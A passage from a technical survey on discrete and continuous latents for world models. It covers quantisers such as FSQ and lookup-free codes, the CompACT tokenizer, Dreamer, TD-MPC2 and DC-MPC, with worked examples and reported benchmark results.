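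Codebook collapse could explain some results of this kind. In a similar test by Mentzer and colleagues, vector quantisation gave its best reconstructions at 2,048 codewords. Larger codebooks never had more than about 1,024 codewords in use, even with an entropy penalty. But collapse would also have spoiled the reconstructions in the MAGVIT-v2 experiment, and those kept improving.

The clearest evidence for the trade-off between reconstruction and prediction comes from Mentzer and colleagues' quantiser, which hardly suffers from codebook collapse. Its reconstructions kept improving up to 65,536 codes, but the generated images stopped improving at about 4,096, while the number of bits needed to compress the codes kept rising.

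Both experiments used still images, which the model generated from only a class label. A world model also takes the last few frames as input, so it can probably work with a larger codebook, though neither study tested this.

### Factors and residuals

A codebook of 262,144 codewords needs an output layer with 262,144 scores. *Language Model Beats Diffusion* avoids this by splitting each 18-bit token into two 9-bit halves and predicting each half with a separate output layer of 512 scores. Product quantisation applies the same idea to the quantiser, giving each part of the latent vector its own small codebook.

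Splitting each code into two parts with separate output layers saves memory and computation, but the layers cannot capture how the parts depend on each other. Suppose a sphere in the maze is equally likely to bounce left or right, and the code for "left" is (3, 7) and for "right" (5, 2). The first layer gives 3 and 5 a probability of one half each, and the second does the same for 7 and 2. If the parts are sampled independently, on average half of the samples are (3, 2) or (5, 7), which represent neither outcome. The model can avoid this by predicting the second part given the first, which takes an extra step.

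Residual quantisation adds detail in stages. The first codebook gives a rough match, a second encodes the remainder, and further ones can follow. In the earlier example with four codewords, the codeword closest to (0.9, 0.2) was (1, 0), which gave a squared error of 0.05 and left a remainder of (−0.1, 0.2). If a second codebook holds (0.25, 0), (−0.25, 0), (0, 0.25) and (0, −0.25), the closest to this remainder is (0, 0.25), so the decoder receives (1, 0.25) and the squared error falls to 0.0125. The two tokens take 4 bits together, and the two codebooks hold 8 codewords in total, compared with 16 for a single 4-bit codebook.

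The later tokens are probably harder to predict. If the encoder's vector drifts from (0.9, 0.2) to (0.9, 0.05), the first token stays the same and the second switches to (−0.25, 0). A flicker too small to matter for the scene can therefore change the second token at every frame.

In *Scaling Speech Tokenizers with Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026), adding residual codebooks cut the word error rate on reconstructed speech, the share of words that a speech recogniser gets wrong, from 4.30 to 2.50 per cent. It also improved speech recognition and speaker verification from the tokens themselves. Enlarging a single codebook from $2^{13}$ to $2^{17}$ entries lowered the error rate from 5.48 to 3.94 per cent. These tests measure what the tokens contain and do not involve a model that has to continue the sequence.

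### Finite scalar quantisation

Finite scalar quantisation (FSQ), the method of Mentzer and colleagues, does without a learned codebook. The encoder outputs a few numbers, usually fewer than ten, and the quantiser squeezes each into a fixed range and rounds it to an integer. If channel $i$ has $L_i$ levels, with $L_i$ odd, then

$$\hat{z}_i = \mathrm{round}\big(\lfloor L_i/2 \rfloor \tanh(z_i)\big), \qquad K = \prod_i L_i$$

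The output of $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1. A channel with five levels doubles this output and rounds it to the nearest integer, so it can only give −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. A channel with an even number of levels also needs a small shift before rounding.

Two channels with five and three levels give 15 codes. If the encoder outputs (0.3, 1.0), the first channel gives $2\tanh(0.3) \approx 0.58$, which rounds to 1, and the second gives $\tanh(1.0) \approx 0.76$, which also rounds to 1. The code is (1, 1). To get a token, the program shifts the values to start at zero, giving (3, 2), and computes $3 + 2 \times 5 = 13$. Token numbers run from 0 to 14.

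The straight-through trick passes the gradient through the rounding. There are no codewords to train, so the loss needs no codebook or commitment terms, and almost all codes stay in use. Mentzer and colleagues recommend at least five levels per channel. For a codebook of about 1,000 codes, they use levels of 8, 5, 5 and 5.

FSQ did about as well as vector quantisation for prediction at moderate codebook sizes. On 256 × 256 ImageNet images, the same masked-generation model reached an FID of 4.53 with FSQ and 4.51 with a learned codebook of 1,024 codes. FSQ did better at larger sizes, where the learned codebook collapsed. At equal size, FSQ's codes were slightly harder to predict, as shown by the larger number of bits needed to compress them.

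FSQ codes also have an order, which a world model can use. In *Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control*, Scannell, Nakhaei and colleagues (2025) built a world model with the 15-code quantiser from the example, applied separately to each dimension of the latent. They compared giving the networks each code as an FSQ vector, a one-hot vector or an integer, and the FSQ vectors worked best on simulated locomotion and robot manipulation. Any two one-hot vectors are equally far apart, so a network has to learn from data that level 1 lies between level 0 and level 2. That order is useful because joint angles and speeds vary smoothly.

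### Lookup-free and bitwise codes

MAGVIT-v2 goes further and keeps only the sign of each channel. With $\log_2 K$ channels, the quantised value and the token are:

$$q(z_i) = \mathrm{sign}(z_i), \qquad \text{token} = \sum_{i=1}^{\log_2 K} 2^{\,i-1}\,\mathbb{1}\{z_i > 0\}$$

Lookup-free quantisation replaces each channel of the encoder output with its sign, so (0.7, −0.2, 0.1) becomes (1, −1, 1). The signs are then read as binary digits, which gives the token $1 + 0 + 4 = 5$. The method is called lookup-free because it doesn't compare the output with stored codewords. Eighteen channels give 262,144 codes.

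With lookup-free quantisation, reconstruction and generation both kept improving as the codebook grew, whereas ordinary vector quantisation made generation worse in the same experiment. *Language Model Beats Diffusion* attributes this to the small capacity of each token's code, which makes a large vocabulary easier to learn. The result seems to conflict with Mentzer and colleagues' finding, for finite scalar quantisation (FSQ), that fewer than five levels per channel gives worse images, because lookup-free quantisation keeps only the sign of each channel and so has two levels. The MAGVIT-v2 tokenizer also had an entropy penalty, which FSQ lacks, and that may explain the difference.

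Later designs vary the codebook's geometry and size. Binary spherical quantisation also uses signs but spreads the codewords evenly over a sphere, according to the survey *Discrete Tokenization for Multimodal LLMs* (2025). *UniWeTok* (2026) has a codebook of $2^{128}$ entries. No network can output a score for each of that many entries, so a model has to predict each code in groups of bits. This brings back the problem of the mismatched halves, with many more pieces to coordinate.

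### Adversarial and semantic training

Squared error favours blurry reconstructions, because an average of the plausible textures gives the lowest expected error. Many image tokenizers therefore add two terms to the loss. A perceptual term compares the features that a pretrained network extracts from the original and the reconstruction. An adversarial term comes from a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish reconstructions from real images while the tokenizer learns to make them indistinguishable.

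Under an adversarial loss, the decoder can generate convincing texture that is not encoded in the tokens. This should help prediction, because the dynamics model does not need to predict every blade of grass. It also changes how to interpret rFID, which does not penalise grass that looks real but differs from the original. The experiments in this section keep the adversarial loss on while varying other factors, so they do not measure its effect on prediction.

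A stronger decoder can also improve reconstructions but worsen the images generated from predicted tokens. *Rethinking the Objectives of Vector-Quantized Tokenizers for Image Synthesis* (2022) found this after adding attention layers to a tokenizer's decoder. The plain tokenizer gave the best generated images.

Semantic training makes the latent encode what a pretrained vision network detects in the image, such as objects and their layout. The clearest evidence that this makes prediction easier comes from continuous latents. In *Where Does Generative Difficulty Reside?*, Plocher, Schölkopf and colleagues (2026) trained one masked generator on several representations of ImageNet, each with 256 vectors per image. Without further tuning of the sampling, the FID (lower is better) was 6.43 for features from DINOv2, a network pretrained without labels, 15.98 for a standard reconstruction-trained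 latent and 43.60 for raw pixels. The DINOv2 and pixel vectors both have 768 components, so vector size cannot explain the gap between them.

Plocher and colleagues found that features from MAE, a network pretrained to fill in hidden patches, gave better image reconstructions than DINOv2 features but much worse generated images. They also hid 95 per cent of each image and examined what the generator inferred about the hidden part. With DINOv2 features it kept a clear global layout, while with pixels it lost much of the structure. A single DINOv2 vector appears to contain more information about the rest of the image, which a model needs to fill in a frame from a few known parts.

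*Visual Generation Tuning* (2025) got a similar result by relaxing a tokenizer's reconstruction objective, which reduced pixel fidelity but improved generation. According to *Lens* (2026), the field has been shifting from tokenizers built for reconstruction to ones built for generation.

### Why a changing codebook is a moving target

Training the tokenizer first and then freezing it, as van den Oord and colleagues did, suits a fixed set of recordings. But an agent that learns while it plays keeps reaching places missing from its early recordings, so many such agents continue training the tokenizer alongside the dynamics model.

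If the codebook is still training while the dynamics model learns, the tokens the dynamics model has to predict can change. Suppose the encoder turns one patch of a frame into (0.55, 0), and the nearest codewords are (0, 0) and (1, 0). The distances are 0.55 and 0.45, so the patch gets the token for (1, 0). Further training then moves that codeword to (1.2, 0). Its distance from the patch is now 0.65, so the patch gets the token for (0, 0) instead. The patch is the same, but the dynamics model now has to learn to predict a different token for it.

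*Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) removed the problem by using a tokenizer whose codewords never change. The test environment was Craftax-classic, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft. Each 63 × 63 pixel frame is a 9 × 9 grid of tiles, and each tile is 7 × 7 pixels.

The tokenizer cuts the frame into 81 tiles and compares the raw pixels of each with the stored codewords. If the squared distance to the nearest codeword is at most 0.75, the tile gets that codeword's index. Otherwise the tokenizer adds the tile to the codebook as a new entry. Decoding pastes the stored tiles back in place. The codebook can grow to 4,096 entries, but each entry always stands for the same tile.

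Dedieu and colleagues built their agent in stages and measured its reward after a million steps of play, as a percentage of the maximum. Human experts score 65.0%.

| Agent | Reward |
|---|---|
| VQ-VAE on the whole image, policy trained on real and generated play | 43.4% |
| VQ-VAE on separate tiles | 58.9% |
| Nearest-neighbour tokenizer on tiles | 65.0% |
| The same, predicting all tokens of the next frame in parallel | 67.4% |

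Cutting the image into tiles helped more than replacing the VQ-VAE did. Removing the nearest-neighbour tokenizer from the final agent lowered its reward to 60.7 per cent, which suggests that the tokenizer adds six or seven points. Dedieu and colleagues attribute this gain to its stable codebook, but the swap also increased the number of codewords from 512 to 4,096 and made reconstruction error very low from the start, because the new tokenizer stores exact tiles.

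They also compared rollouts of 20 steps on 160 recorded sequences. A separate network read the game's contents, such as terrain and inventory, from each predicted frame. The final agent's world model was the most accurate at every step. The whole-image VQ-VAE model broke the game's rules more often, for example by adding wood to the inventory for no reason. But the final model also predicted its tokens in parallel, so the test does not show how much of its advantage came from the codebook.

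The method depends on the patches matching the game's grid. The reward fell to 57.3 per cent with patches of 5 × 5 pixels and to 45.6 per cent with 9 × 9, about the level of the whole-image VQ-VAE. Patches rarely repeat in camera footage, so the codebook would fill with near-duplicates. Dedieu and colleagues suggest building a similar stable codebook from the features of a pretrained network, which vary less with surface appearance.

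Finite scalar quantisation (FSQ) uses fixed codes, which Scannell and colleagues credit with more stable early training, but an encoder that is still learning can move a frame from one code to another. With a frozen encoder and an FSQ layer trained in advance, both the codes and the code assigned to each frame stay fixed.

### CompACT: 8 tokens per image

*Planning in 8 Tokens* presents a tokenizer called CompACT, based on the idea that a planner needs to know where things are but can do without textures, lighting and shadows. A frozen DINOv3 network turns the image into a grid of feature vectors. Eight or sixteen learned query vectors then collect information from the whole grid through attention, so a token can represent an object instead of a fixed square of the picture. A finite scalar quantisation (FSQ) layer with levels 8, 8, 8, 5, 5 and 5 rounds each result to one of 64,000 codes,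 or about 16 bits, so an 8-token image takes about 128 bits.

No decoder could recover the original picture from 128 bits, so CompACT's decoder generates an image that matches the tokens. Over 16 passes, it fills in the 196 or 256 tokens of an ordinary image tokenizer, whose own decoder turns them into pixels. This process invents plausible fine detail. With 16 tokens, replacing the generative step with a single-pass decoder worsened rFID from 2.40 to 28.80.

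The main test was robot navigation towards a goal image. For each decision, the planner tried 80 candidate paths with three rollouts of eight steps each, or 1,920 calls to the world model in total. The error is the distance between the planned and recorded paths, measured on two sets of recordings, RECON and SCAND. The comparison includes SD-VAE, the continuous latent of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which has 784 vectors per image, and FlexTok, another discrete tokenizer designed for small numbers of tokens.

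| Tokenizer | Tokens per image | Path error, RECON | Path error, SCAND | Seconds per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-VAE (continuous) | 784 | 1.262 | 1.065 | 178.8 |
| FlexTok | 64 | 1.484 | 1.578 | 16.7 |
| FlexTok | 16 | 1.625 | 1.503 | 14.5 |
| CompACT | 16 | 1.330 | 1.358 | 5.8 |
| CompACT | 8 | 1.373 | 1.391 | 4.8 |

With 8 tokens, planning was 37 times as fast as with 784, and the error was 9 per cent higher on RECON and 31 per cent higher on SCAND. The claim that planning works about as well with the compact tokens therefore holds for only one of the two datasets. The speedup has two causes, which the comparison does not separate. CompACT's dynamics model handles fewer tokens, and it fills them in over four or eight passes, while the continuous model removes noise over many steps. Comparing predictions with the goal in token space, without decoding any images, cut the planning time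 with 16 tokens to 2.15 seconds and slightly reduced accuracy.

In a simulated robot-arm task, where the robot carried out the plans, the 16-token version and a 256-token tokenizer each succeeded in 56 per cent of attempts, but the 16-token version needed fewer action steps on average (55 against 67). The paper describes this test as preliminary.

On RoboNet, a collection of robot recordings, CompACT did much better than the 256-token tokenizer at generating video that matched given actions. A second model tried to recover the actions from the video, and its error was 0.11 with CompACT's 16 tokens and 0.34 with the 256-token tokenizer. CompACT had been fine-tuned on RoboNet and the other tokenizer had not, which may account for some of the gap.

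The supplement to *Planning in 8 Tokens* also gives a theoretical argument for using only 128 bits. If each observation has exactly one best action $a^*$, a planner needs at least $H(a^*)$ bits, the entropy of the best action, and some encoder achieves that minimum. Robot actions have only a few dimensions, so the minimum is far below 128 bits. But the encoder in the proof outputs the best action directly, so it has already solved the planning problem. The proof therefore shows that 128 bits could be enough, but not whether CompACT's 128 bits contain the information needed to choose the best action. DINOv3's training determined what its features contain before anyone specified the robot's task.

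In one ablation, training the vision network for reconstruction along with the other components, instead of freezing it, raised the navigation error on RECON from 1.330 to 1.472. Other models save tokens by encoding only the change between frames, but *Planning in 8 Tokens* argues that this works less well for long horizons and large changes of viewpoint.

### Semantic and geometric guidance for driving

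CompACT gets its semantics from a frozen encoder. Yao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Driving Tokens*, put semantic and geometric goals into the training loss and measured each one's effect. Their tokenizer encodes images from a car's front camera, using both the pixels and frozen DINOv3 features. It has to reconstruct the picture and, in the guided versions, the DINOv3 features too. A further version must also allow a small network to read off the depth of the scene and the car's movement between two neighbouring frames. The last version replaces the single codebook with four codebooks of 4,096 entries, which raises the capacity from 14 to 48 bits per patch. (The Orbis tokenizer uses two codebooks of 16,384.)

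To test the tokens, Yao and colleagues froze each tokenizer and trained the same small planner on its output. They evaluated the planners on the driving benchmark NAVSIM, which gives a score out of 100 that combines collisions, staying on the road, safety margins, comfort and progress.

| Training goals | Codebooks | PSNR | Planning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 1 | 25.96 | 85.5 |
| Pixels and DINOv3 features | 1 | 26.51 | 89.4 |
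| Pixels, features, depth and movement | 1 | 23.90 | 90.9 |
| Pixels, features, depth and movement | 4 | 26.33 | 91.8 |

The geometric training objectives made the reconstructions clearly worse and the planning better. The tokenizer in the third row has the lowest PSNR of the four, but planning with it scored 5.4 points higher than planning with the tokenizer trained on pixels alone. Most of the planning gain from geometry was in progress along the route. Using four codebooks recovered most of the lost picture quality, which suggests that appearance and geometry had been competing for the 14 bits.

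The planner reads the current frame's tokens and never runs a rollout, so these scores measure what the tokens contain but not how predictable they are. To test predictability, Yao and colleagues trained a billion-parameter dynamics model to predict four seconds of driving from three frames. It achieved better FID and FVD than the baseline. The default tokenizer in that experiment had semantic guidance but no geometry, so whether the geometric tokens are as easy to predict is unknown.

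### Choosing a tokenizer by its reconstruction score

Mentzer and colleagues point out that the FID of a tokenizer's reconstructions is what a generator would reach if it predicted the tokens perfectly, so a reconstruction score describes the best case. If a tokenizer fails to encode the ball in a ball game, no dynamics model working from its tokens can follow the ball, which is a good reason to reject the tokenizer.

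A good reconstruction score is a much weaker guide to the quality of predicted frames, because the decoder receives different input when a model is predicting. *A Latent Distribution Perspective on Evaluating and Improving Latent Generative Models* (2026) makes this point about continuous latents. In reconstruction the decoder receives latents of real images, but in generation it receives a model's output, which follows a different distribution. Tokens have the same problem, since a model can combine them into a grid that no real frame would produce.

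Reconstruction and generation tend to improve together when the number of tokens and the generator stay the same and the quantiser wastes less. The 343-million-parameter version of the image generator LlamaGen has an FID of 3.81 with its original tokenizer. *Mitigating Premature Discretization with Progressive Quantization for Robust Vector Tokenization* (2026) improved rFID from 2.19 to 1.86 and reached a generation FID of 3.15 at that size. Chang and colleagues, with an rFID of 1.17 to 1.30, reached 2.39. *DINO-Tok* (2025), whose discrete tokenizer works on DINO features, had the best rFID of these, 1.10, but its generation FID was 2.66, so even in this favourable setting the best reconstruction did not give the best generation.

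Reconstruction scores are more misleading when the candidate tokenizers differ in codebook size, decoder strength or training goals. In Yao and colleagues' comparison, the version with semantic guidance alone had the best rFID, PSNR and structural similarity of all the tokenizers tested, including two from earlier driving models. The version with geometry and four codebooks was worse on all three measures but scored higher on planning, 91.8 to 89.4, so choosing by reconstruction would have meant picking the worse tokenizer for driving.

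A more informative way to compare tokenizers with the same number of bits per frame is to train a small dynamics model on each one's tokens and score its rollouts or plans. Dedieu et al. and *Planning in 8 Tokens* both did this, and their results depended on details of the task, such as the size of a game's tiles or the choice of navigation dataset.

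## Predicting a class or predicting a vector

A dynamics model that predicts tokens is a classifier, while one that predicts continuous latents outputs a vector of real numbers. The simplest way to train the continuous model is regression, where the network outputs one vector and the loss is its squared distance from the true one. The best-known argument for discrete latents is that regression fails when the future is uncertain.

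### The averaging problem

Suppose a sphere in the maze is about to move to position −1 (left) or +1 (right) with equal chance, and nothing in the past frames reveals which. If a regression model predicts position $m$, its expected squared error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(m+1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(m-1)^2 = m^2 + 1$$

The expected error is smallest at $m = 0$, so the best prediction under this loss puts the sphere in the middle, where it never goes. Always predicting "right" would give a possible future, but its expected error is 2 instead of 1. Expected squared error is always smallest at the mean of the possible outcomes, and more data or a larger network will not change that. In a rollout the error carries over, because the next step starts from a state that the environment never produces.

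If a sphere is equally likely to end up on the left or the right, a classifier with one codeword for each outcome has its lowest expected cross-entropy, 1 bit, when it gives each a probability of one half. Sampling from these probabilities then puts the sphere on the left in about half the rollouts and on the right in the rest.

This argument for classifiers has two weak points. A latent usually consists of many tokens or variables, and a model that samples them separately can still combine part of one future with part of another, as in the earlier two-part code example. Cross-entropy also ignores distance. If the model gives the true codeword a probability of 0.1, the loss is 3.3 bits whether the other 0.9 went to codewords for a neighbouring position or for one across the room. Squared error penalises the nearby error less, which suits quantities that vary smoothly.

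### Continuous models that do not average

The averaging problem affects models that output a single vector. A continuous model can instead predict a probability distribution, and whether the problem remains depends on the shape of that distribution.

A single Gaussian does not help much here. Suppose the two outcomes are small clusters around −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The Gaussian that fits them best has mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. Its density is highest at 0, between the clusters, and only about one sample in five falls within 0.2 of either cluster's centre. A mixture of two Gaussians can fit both clusters.

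Flow matching also handles the two outcomes, although it trains with squared error. The network's best prediction is an average over all the clean values that could have produced its noisy input, and this average changes as the noise disappears. In the sphere example, with the outcomes at exactly −1 and +1, the average outcome given a noisy value $x^\tau$ is

$$m = \tanh\left(\frac{(1-\tau)\,x^\tau}{\tau^2}\right)$$

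and the velocity is $(x^\tau - m)/\tau$. Suppose generation takes four steps and starts from a noise value of 0.30:

| Noise level $\tau$ | Current value | Average outcome $m$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| 0.25 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1.00 | |

At the first step the network predicts the midpoint, as the regression model does. But the value stays slightly above zero, and this becomes stronger evidence for "right" as the noise level falls, so generation ends at +1. A start from −0.30 ends at −1. Since the noise is symmetric, half the samples end at +1 and half at −1.

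Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, note the same averaging effect at high noise levels, where the flow-matching loss only trains the network to predict the mean of the dataset. They therefore give examples of pure noise a tenth of the weight of clean ones. Averaging is a good reason to avoid plain regression in an uncertain environment, but not a reason to prefer tokens to a continuous generative model. Such a model does need several passes per frame, while regression needs one.

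### Dreamer's categorical latents

Dreamer is a series of agents that learn to act inside their own world models. The first version, like its predecessor PlaNet, represented each image with Gaussian variables. DreamerV2, which Danijar Hafner and three co-authors presented in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), replaced these with 32 categorical variables of 32 classes each. A sample of all 32, written as one-hot vectors, is a list of 1,024 numbers, of which 32 are ones and the rest zeros. It can carry at most $32 \times 5 = 160$ bits. DreamerV2 uses straight-through gradients to backpropagate through the sampling step.

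The categorical variables are only part of the model's state. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) describes the other part in the later DreamerV3 as a deterministic recurrent state, a vector that the network updates at every step and that carries information from earlier frames. From this vector, the dynamics model predicts the 32 sets of probabilities before the next image arrives. Part of the training loss is the gap between its predicted probabilities $p$ and the encoder's probabilities $q$ for the same image:

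$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_{i=1}^{32} \sum_{k=1}^{32} q_{ik} \log \frac{q_{ik}}{p_{ik}}$$

The DreamerV2 team compared categorical with Gaussian latents on 55 Atari games. The categorical version scored higher on 42, lower on 8, and tied on 5. The team said it did not know why and offered four hypotheses.

The first hypothesis is a form of the averaging argument. The encoder produces a mixture of distributions across many similar situations, and the dynamics model must match that mixture with a single distribution. An exact match is possible with categorical distributions, because a mixture of them is also categorical, but a mixture of Gaussians is usually not a Gaussian. The second hypothesis is that the sparse code, with 32 active entries out of 1,024, helps the agent generalise. The third is that categorical variables may be easier to train, because the straight-through gradient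 leaves out a factor that could make gradients explode or vanish. The fourth is that categorical variables may suit Atari games, where much of the change is abrupt, such as when the player enters a new room or an enemy disappears.

Replacing the Gaussians changed all four things at once, so the comparison cannot separate the hypotheses. It also used game scores, which depend on the policy as well as on prediction accuracy. Google Research's *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, the blog post that accompanied the paper, stated more confidently that the categorical variables led to more accurate predictions of future representations.

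The fourth hypothesis implies that the advantage should shrink in environments that change smoothly, and some early evidence supports this. *DreamingV2* (2022) combined the 32 × 32 latents with a world model that does not reconstruct images. On several simulated control tasks, including one where a finger turns an object, the discrete latents scored worse than continuous ones.

DreamerV3, the subject of *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), kept the categorical latents and made their training more robust. One change was to mix every set of probabilities with 1 per cent of a uniform distribution. With 32 classes, this gives each class a probability of at least 0.03 per cent, so a surprising outcome cannot produce an infinite loss. DreamerV3 used the same training settings for Atari, Minecraft and simulated robots.

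The next version, Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap), gave up discrete latents. It compresses video into continuous vectors and predicts them with a form of flow matching that needs four passes per frame. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft after training only on recorded play, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. *CausalDreamer* (2026) builds on a 350-million-parameter world model that follows the same recipe. Dreamer 4's success shows that a continuous model can support long and complicated behaviour, but not that continuous latents are better, because Dreamer 4 also replaced the recurrent network with a Transformer and trained on a different objective.

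### TD-MPC2: a single vector with no decoder

*TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) presents an agent for continuous control, where actions are real numbers such as the torques at a robot's joints. The agent's dynamics model is deterministic and predicts one next latent from the current latent and an action. It has no decoder and is trained with squared error against the encoder's latent for the real next observation.

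In most of these tasks, the averaging problem doesn't arise if the latent contains the full state, because the simulator's physics is deterministic. Only one next state is then possible, and the mean is the right answer. Hansen and colleagues tested their agent on 104 simulated tasks with one set of training settings, and it did better than DreamerV3 in all four groups of tasks. The gap was large on hard locomotion and on handling objects. On ten tasks with image input, the two agents were about equal.

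TD-MPC2 divides its 512-number latent vector into 64 groups of eight and applies a softmax to each group, a step Hansen and colleagues named SimNorm. The eight numbers in a group are then positive and add up to one, like the class probabilities of a categorical variable. TD-MPC2 keeps all eight numbers rather than sampling one class from them, as DreamerV2 would. Hansen and colleagues describe SimNorm as a soft variant of a VQ-VAE's discrete codes and found it essential for stable training.

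TD-MPC2 also predicts classes, but only for rewards and long-term values. It divides the range of each into 101 bins and trains with cross-entropy, because rewards differ greatly in size between tasks. Hansen and colleagues kept regression for the latent because SimNorm already fixes its scale, and because 101 bins for each of its 512 dimensions would require 51,712 outputs, which would take too much computation.

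Deterministic latent prediction is still in use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, still ranks TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control. BMPC, a later agent that *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) uses as a reference, also predicts the next latent deterministically.

### DC-MPC: a classifier for continuous control

Scannell and colleagues asked whether discrete latents would help on the same kind of task. Their agent, DC-MPC (Discrete Codebook Model Predictive Control), takes in lists of measurements such as joint angles and speeds, not images.

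The encoder turns an observation into 512 pairs of numbers (1,024 pairs for the simulated dog and humanoid). Finite scalar quantisation rounds each pair to one of the same 15 codes as in the earlier example. Each code carries about 3.9 bits, so 512 codes can carry about 2,000 bits. An observation in Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, has 39 numbers, or 1,248 bits at 32 bits each. The latent there can hold more bits than the observation, so any benefit from the discrete codes does not come from heavy compression.

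For each of the 512 dimensions, the dynamics model outputs 15 scores, which a softmax turns into probabilities. Training runs the model forward for several steps from a real observation and compares its predictions with the codes of the real later observations:

$$L = \sum_{h=0}^{H} \gamma^h \Big[ \mathrm{CE}\big(p(\hat{c}_{h+1} \mid \hat{c}_h, a_h),\ c_{h+1}\big) + (\hat{r}_h - r_h)^2 \Big]$$

Here $\hat{c}_h$ is the model's own code at step $h$, $c_{h+1}$ is the encoder's code for the real next observation, and $a_h$ is the action. The predicted and true rewards are $\hat{r}_h$ and $r_h$. CE is the cross-entropy, $H$ is 5, and $\gamma$ is 0.9, so later steps count a little less.

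At each step, the model samples a code from the predicted probabilities and feeds it back as the next input. It uses the straight-through Gumbel-softmax, so gradients from the error at step five can still reach the encoder at step zero. Unlike teacher forcing, this trains the model on inputs that contain its own mistakes.

### Which part of DC-MPC helps

DC-MPC differs from a plain regression model in its discrete codes, its classification loss and its sampled training rollouts. To separate the effects of these differences, Scannell and colleagues built five versions of the agent and compared their scores after 500,000 steps of experience. They used ten Meta-World tasks and ten from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies that must balance, walk or reach.

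| Latent | Loss | Rollout in training |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Squared error | Deterministic |
| Continuous with SimNorm | Squared error | Deterministic |
| Discrete | Squared error | Deterministic |
| Discrete | Cross-entropy | Deterministic |
| Discrete | Cross-entropy | Sampled |

The discrete latent with squared error learned faster than the continuous one. Both used the same loss and rollout, so this comparison is the study's cleanest evidence for discrete codes themselves. The full method, with cross-entropy and sampling, did better still. Cross-entropy without sampling did not give the same gain, so Scannell and colleagues conclude that the benefit came from the sampling, not the loss.

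That conclusion is less certain because the comparison changes both the sampling and the kinds of distribution the model can express. In the version without sampling, the network predicts a single point, and the scores for the 15 codes depend on their distances to that point. The scores fall with distance, so the model cannot give high probability to two codes that are far apart and low probability to those between them, which the full method can do.

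Scannell and colleagues also tried sampling with continuous latents. One version predicted a Gaussian and another a mixture of three Gaussians. Both were trained to maximise the likelihood of the true next latent. These models sometimes learned faster than the deterministic continuous model on the Control Suite, but did far worse on Meta-World. The published curves cover three locomotion tasks and one Meta-World task, in which a robot arm assembles two parts.

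The mixture's failure is a problem for the averaging argument, because a mixture can represent "left" and "right" as separate outcomes. If that ability explained the discrete model's advantage, the mixture should have performed almost as well. However, the mixture may have been harder to train. Scannell and colleagues did not test flow matching or any other diffusion-type model, but list diffusion as future work.

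Scannell and colleagues note that sampling helped even though the environments are deterministic. Predictions can still be uncertain when the model has been trained on little data or its latent lacks some detail of the state. Sampling might also help by acting as training noise, so that later steps learn to handle imperfect inputs. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

A later result suggests that the benefit comes from the loss instead. Nakhaei, Luck and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on fixed recordings of many related tasks and tested them on new ones. All four had worked on DC-MPC. In an appendix comparing latent designs, they found that the gain came from cross-entropy, not discretisation, and their main method uses continuous latents with squared error. Their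 setting differs because they use the world model only to shape the representation, not to plan. But the two studies still disagree about the source of the benefit, so no single ingredient has solid support as the cause.

### What the other networks receive

Besides the dynamics model, the latent is an input to a network that predicts the reward, others that estimate long-term value, and the policy, which proposes actions. When Scannell and colleagues compared FSQ vectors with one-hot vectors and integers, they changed only the input to these other networks. They kept the FSQ codes as input to the dynamics model because the agent learned nothing when they used either alternative there.

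The agent with integer labels struggled to learn to make the humanoid walk. Integer labels put all 15 codes on one line, although the codes differ in two directions. The agent with one-hot vectors learned as much from each step of experience as the agent with FSQ codes on every task except the humanoid walk, but it took much longer to train. With 512 dimensions, a one-hot input has 7,680 numbers and an FSQ input has 1,024.

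Codebook size mattered little when Scannell and colleagues tried 8, 15, 32 and 64 codes per dimension on four tasks. The best number varied with the task, and larger codebooks could slow learning. Varying the number of dimensions from 128 to 1,024 also had little effect, except that the smallest latents reduced performance on the hard tasks.

### Planning with the average code

DC-MPC uses its model to plan three steps ahead. At each decision, the planner draws 512 random action sequences and 24 from the policy, scores them with the model, and refines its choice six times. It then carries out only the first action and plans again from the new observation. A learned value function estimates the return beyond the third step.

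In these planning rollouts the program does not sample. It replaces the next code with the average of all 15 codes, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\hat{c}_{h+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{15} P(c^{(i)} \mid \hat{c}_h, a_h)\; c^{(i)}$$

After scaling, the first channel of a code takes the values −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to (0.5, 0) and 0.3 to (1, 0). The average is (0.65, 0), which is not in the codebook. Planning rollouts use this average, so they leave the codebook after the first step, and DC-MPC's gain in planning cannot come from rounding away errors. Rounding happens only when the encoder processes a real observation and, during training, when the program samples codes.

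Averaging also brings back the problem that classification was meant to solve. If the model gives (−1, 0) and (1, 0) a probability of one half each, the planner receives their midpoint, (0, 0). Scannell and colleagues chose averaging because sampling added randomness to the scores of the action sequences, and they argue that it works because FSQ codes are ordered, so an average falls sensibly between them. When the model gives one code nearly all the probability, as it can in a deterministic simulator, the average is close to that code.

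Their test of a learned codebook supports the point about order. They replaced FSQ with vector quantisation, using 256 codewords updated by a moving average. On the humanoid walk, the learned codebook nearly matched FSQ when the planner averaged the codewords, but fell far behind when the planner sampled them. On a reaching task with a small target, sampling was better than averaging. FSQ did as well or better on all four tasks without having to switch between the two. Learned codewords have no built-in order, so a point halfway between two of them need not mean anything.

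### DC-MPC against TD-MPC2

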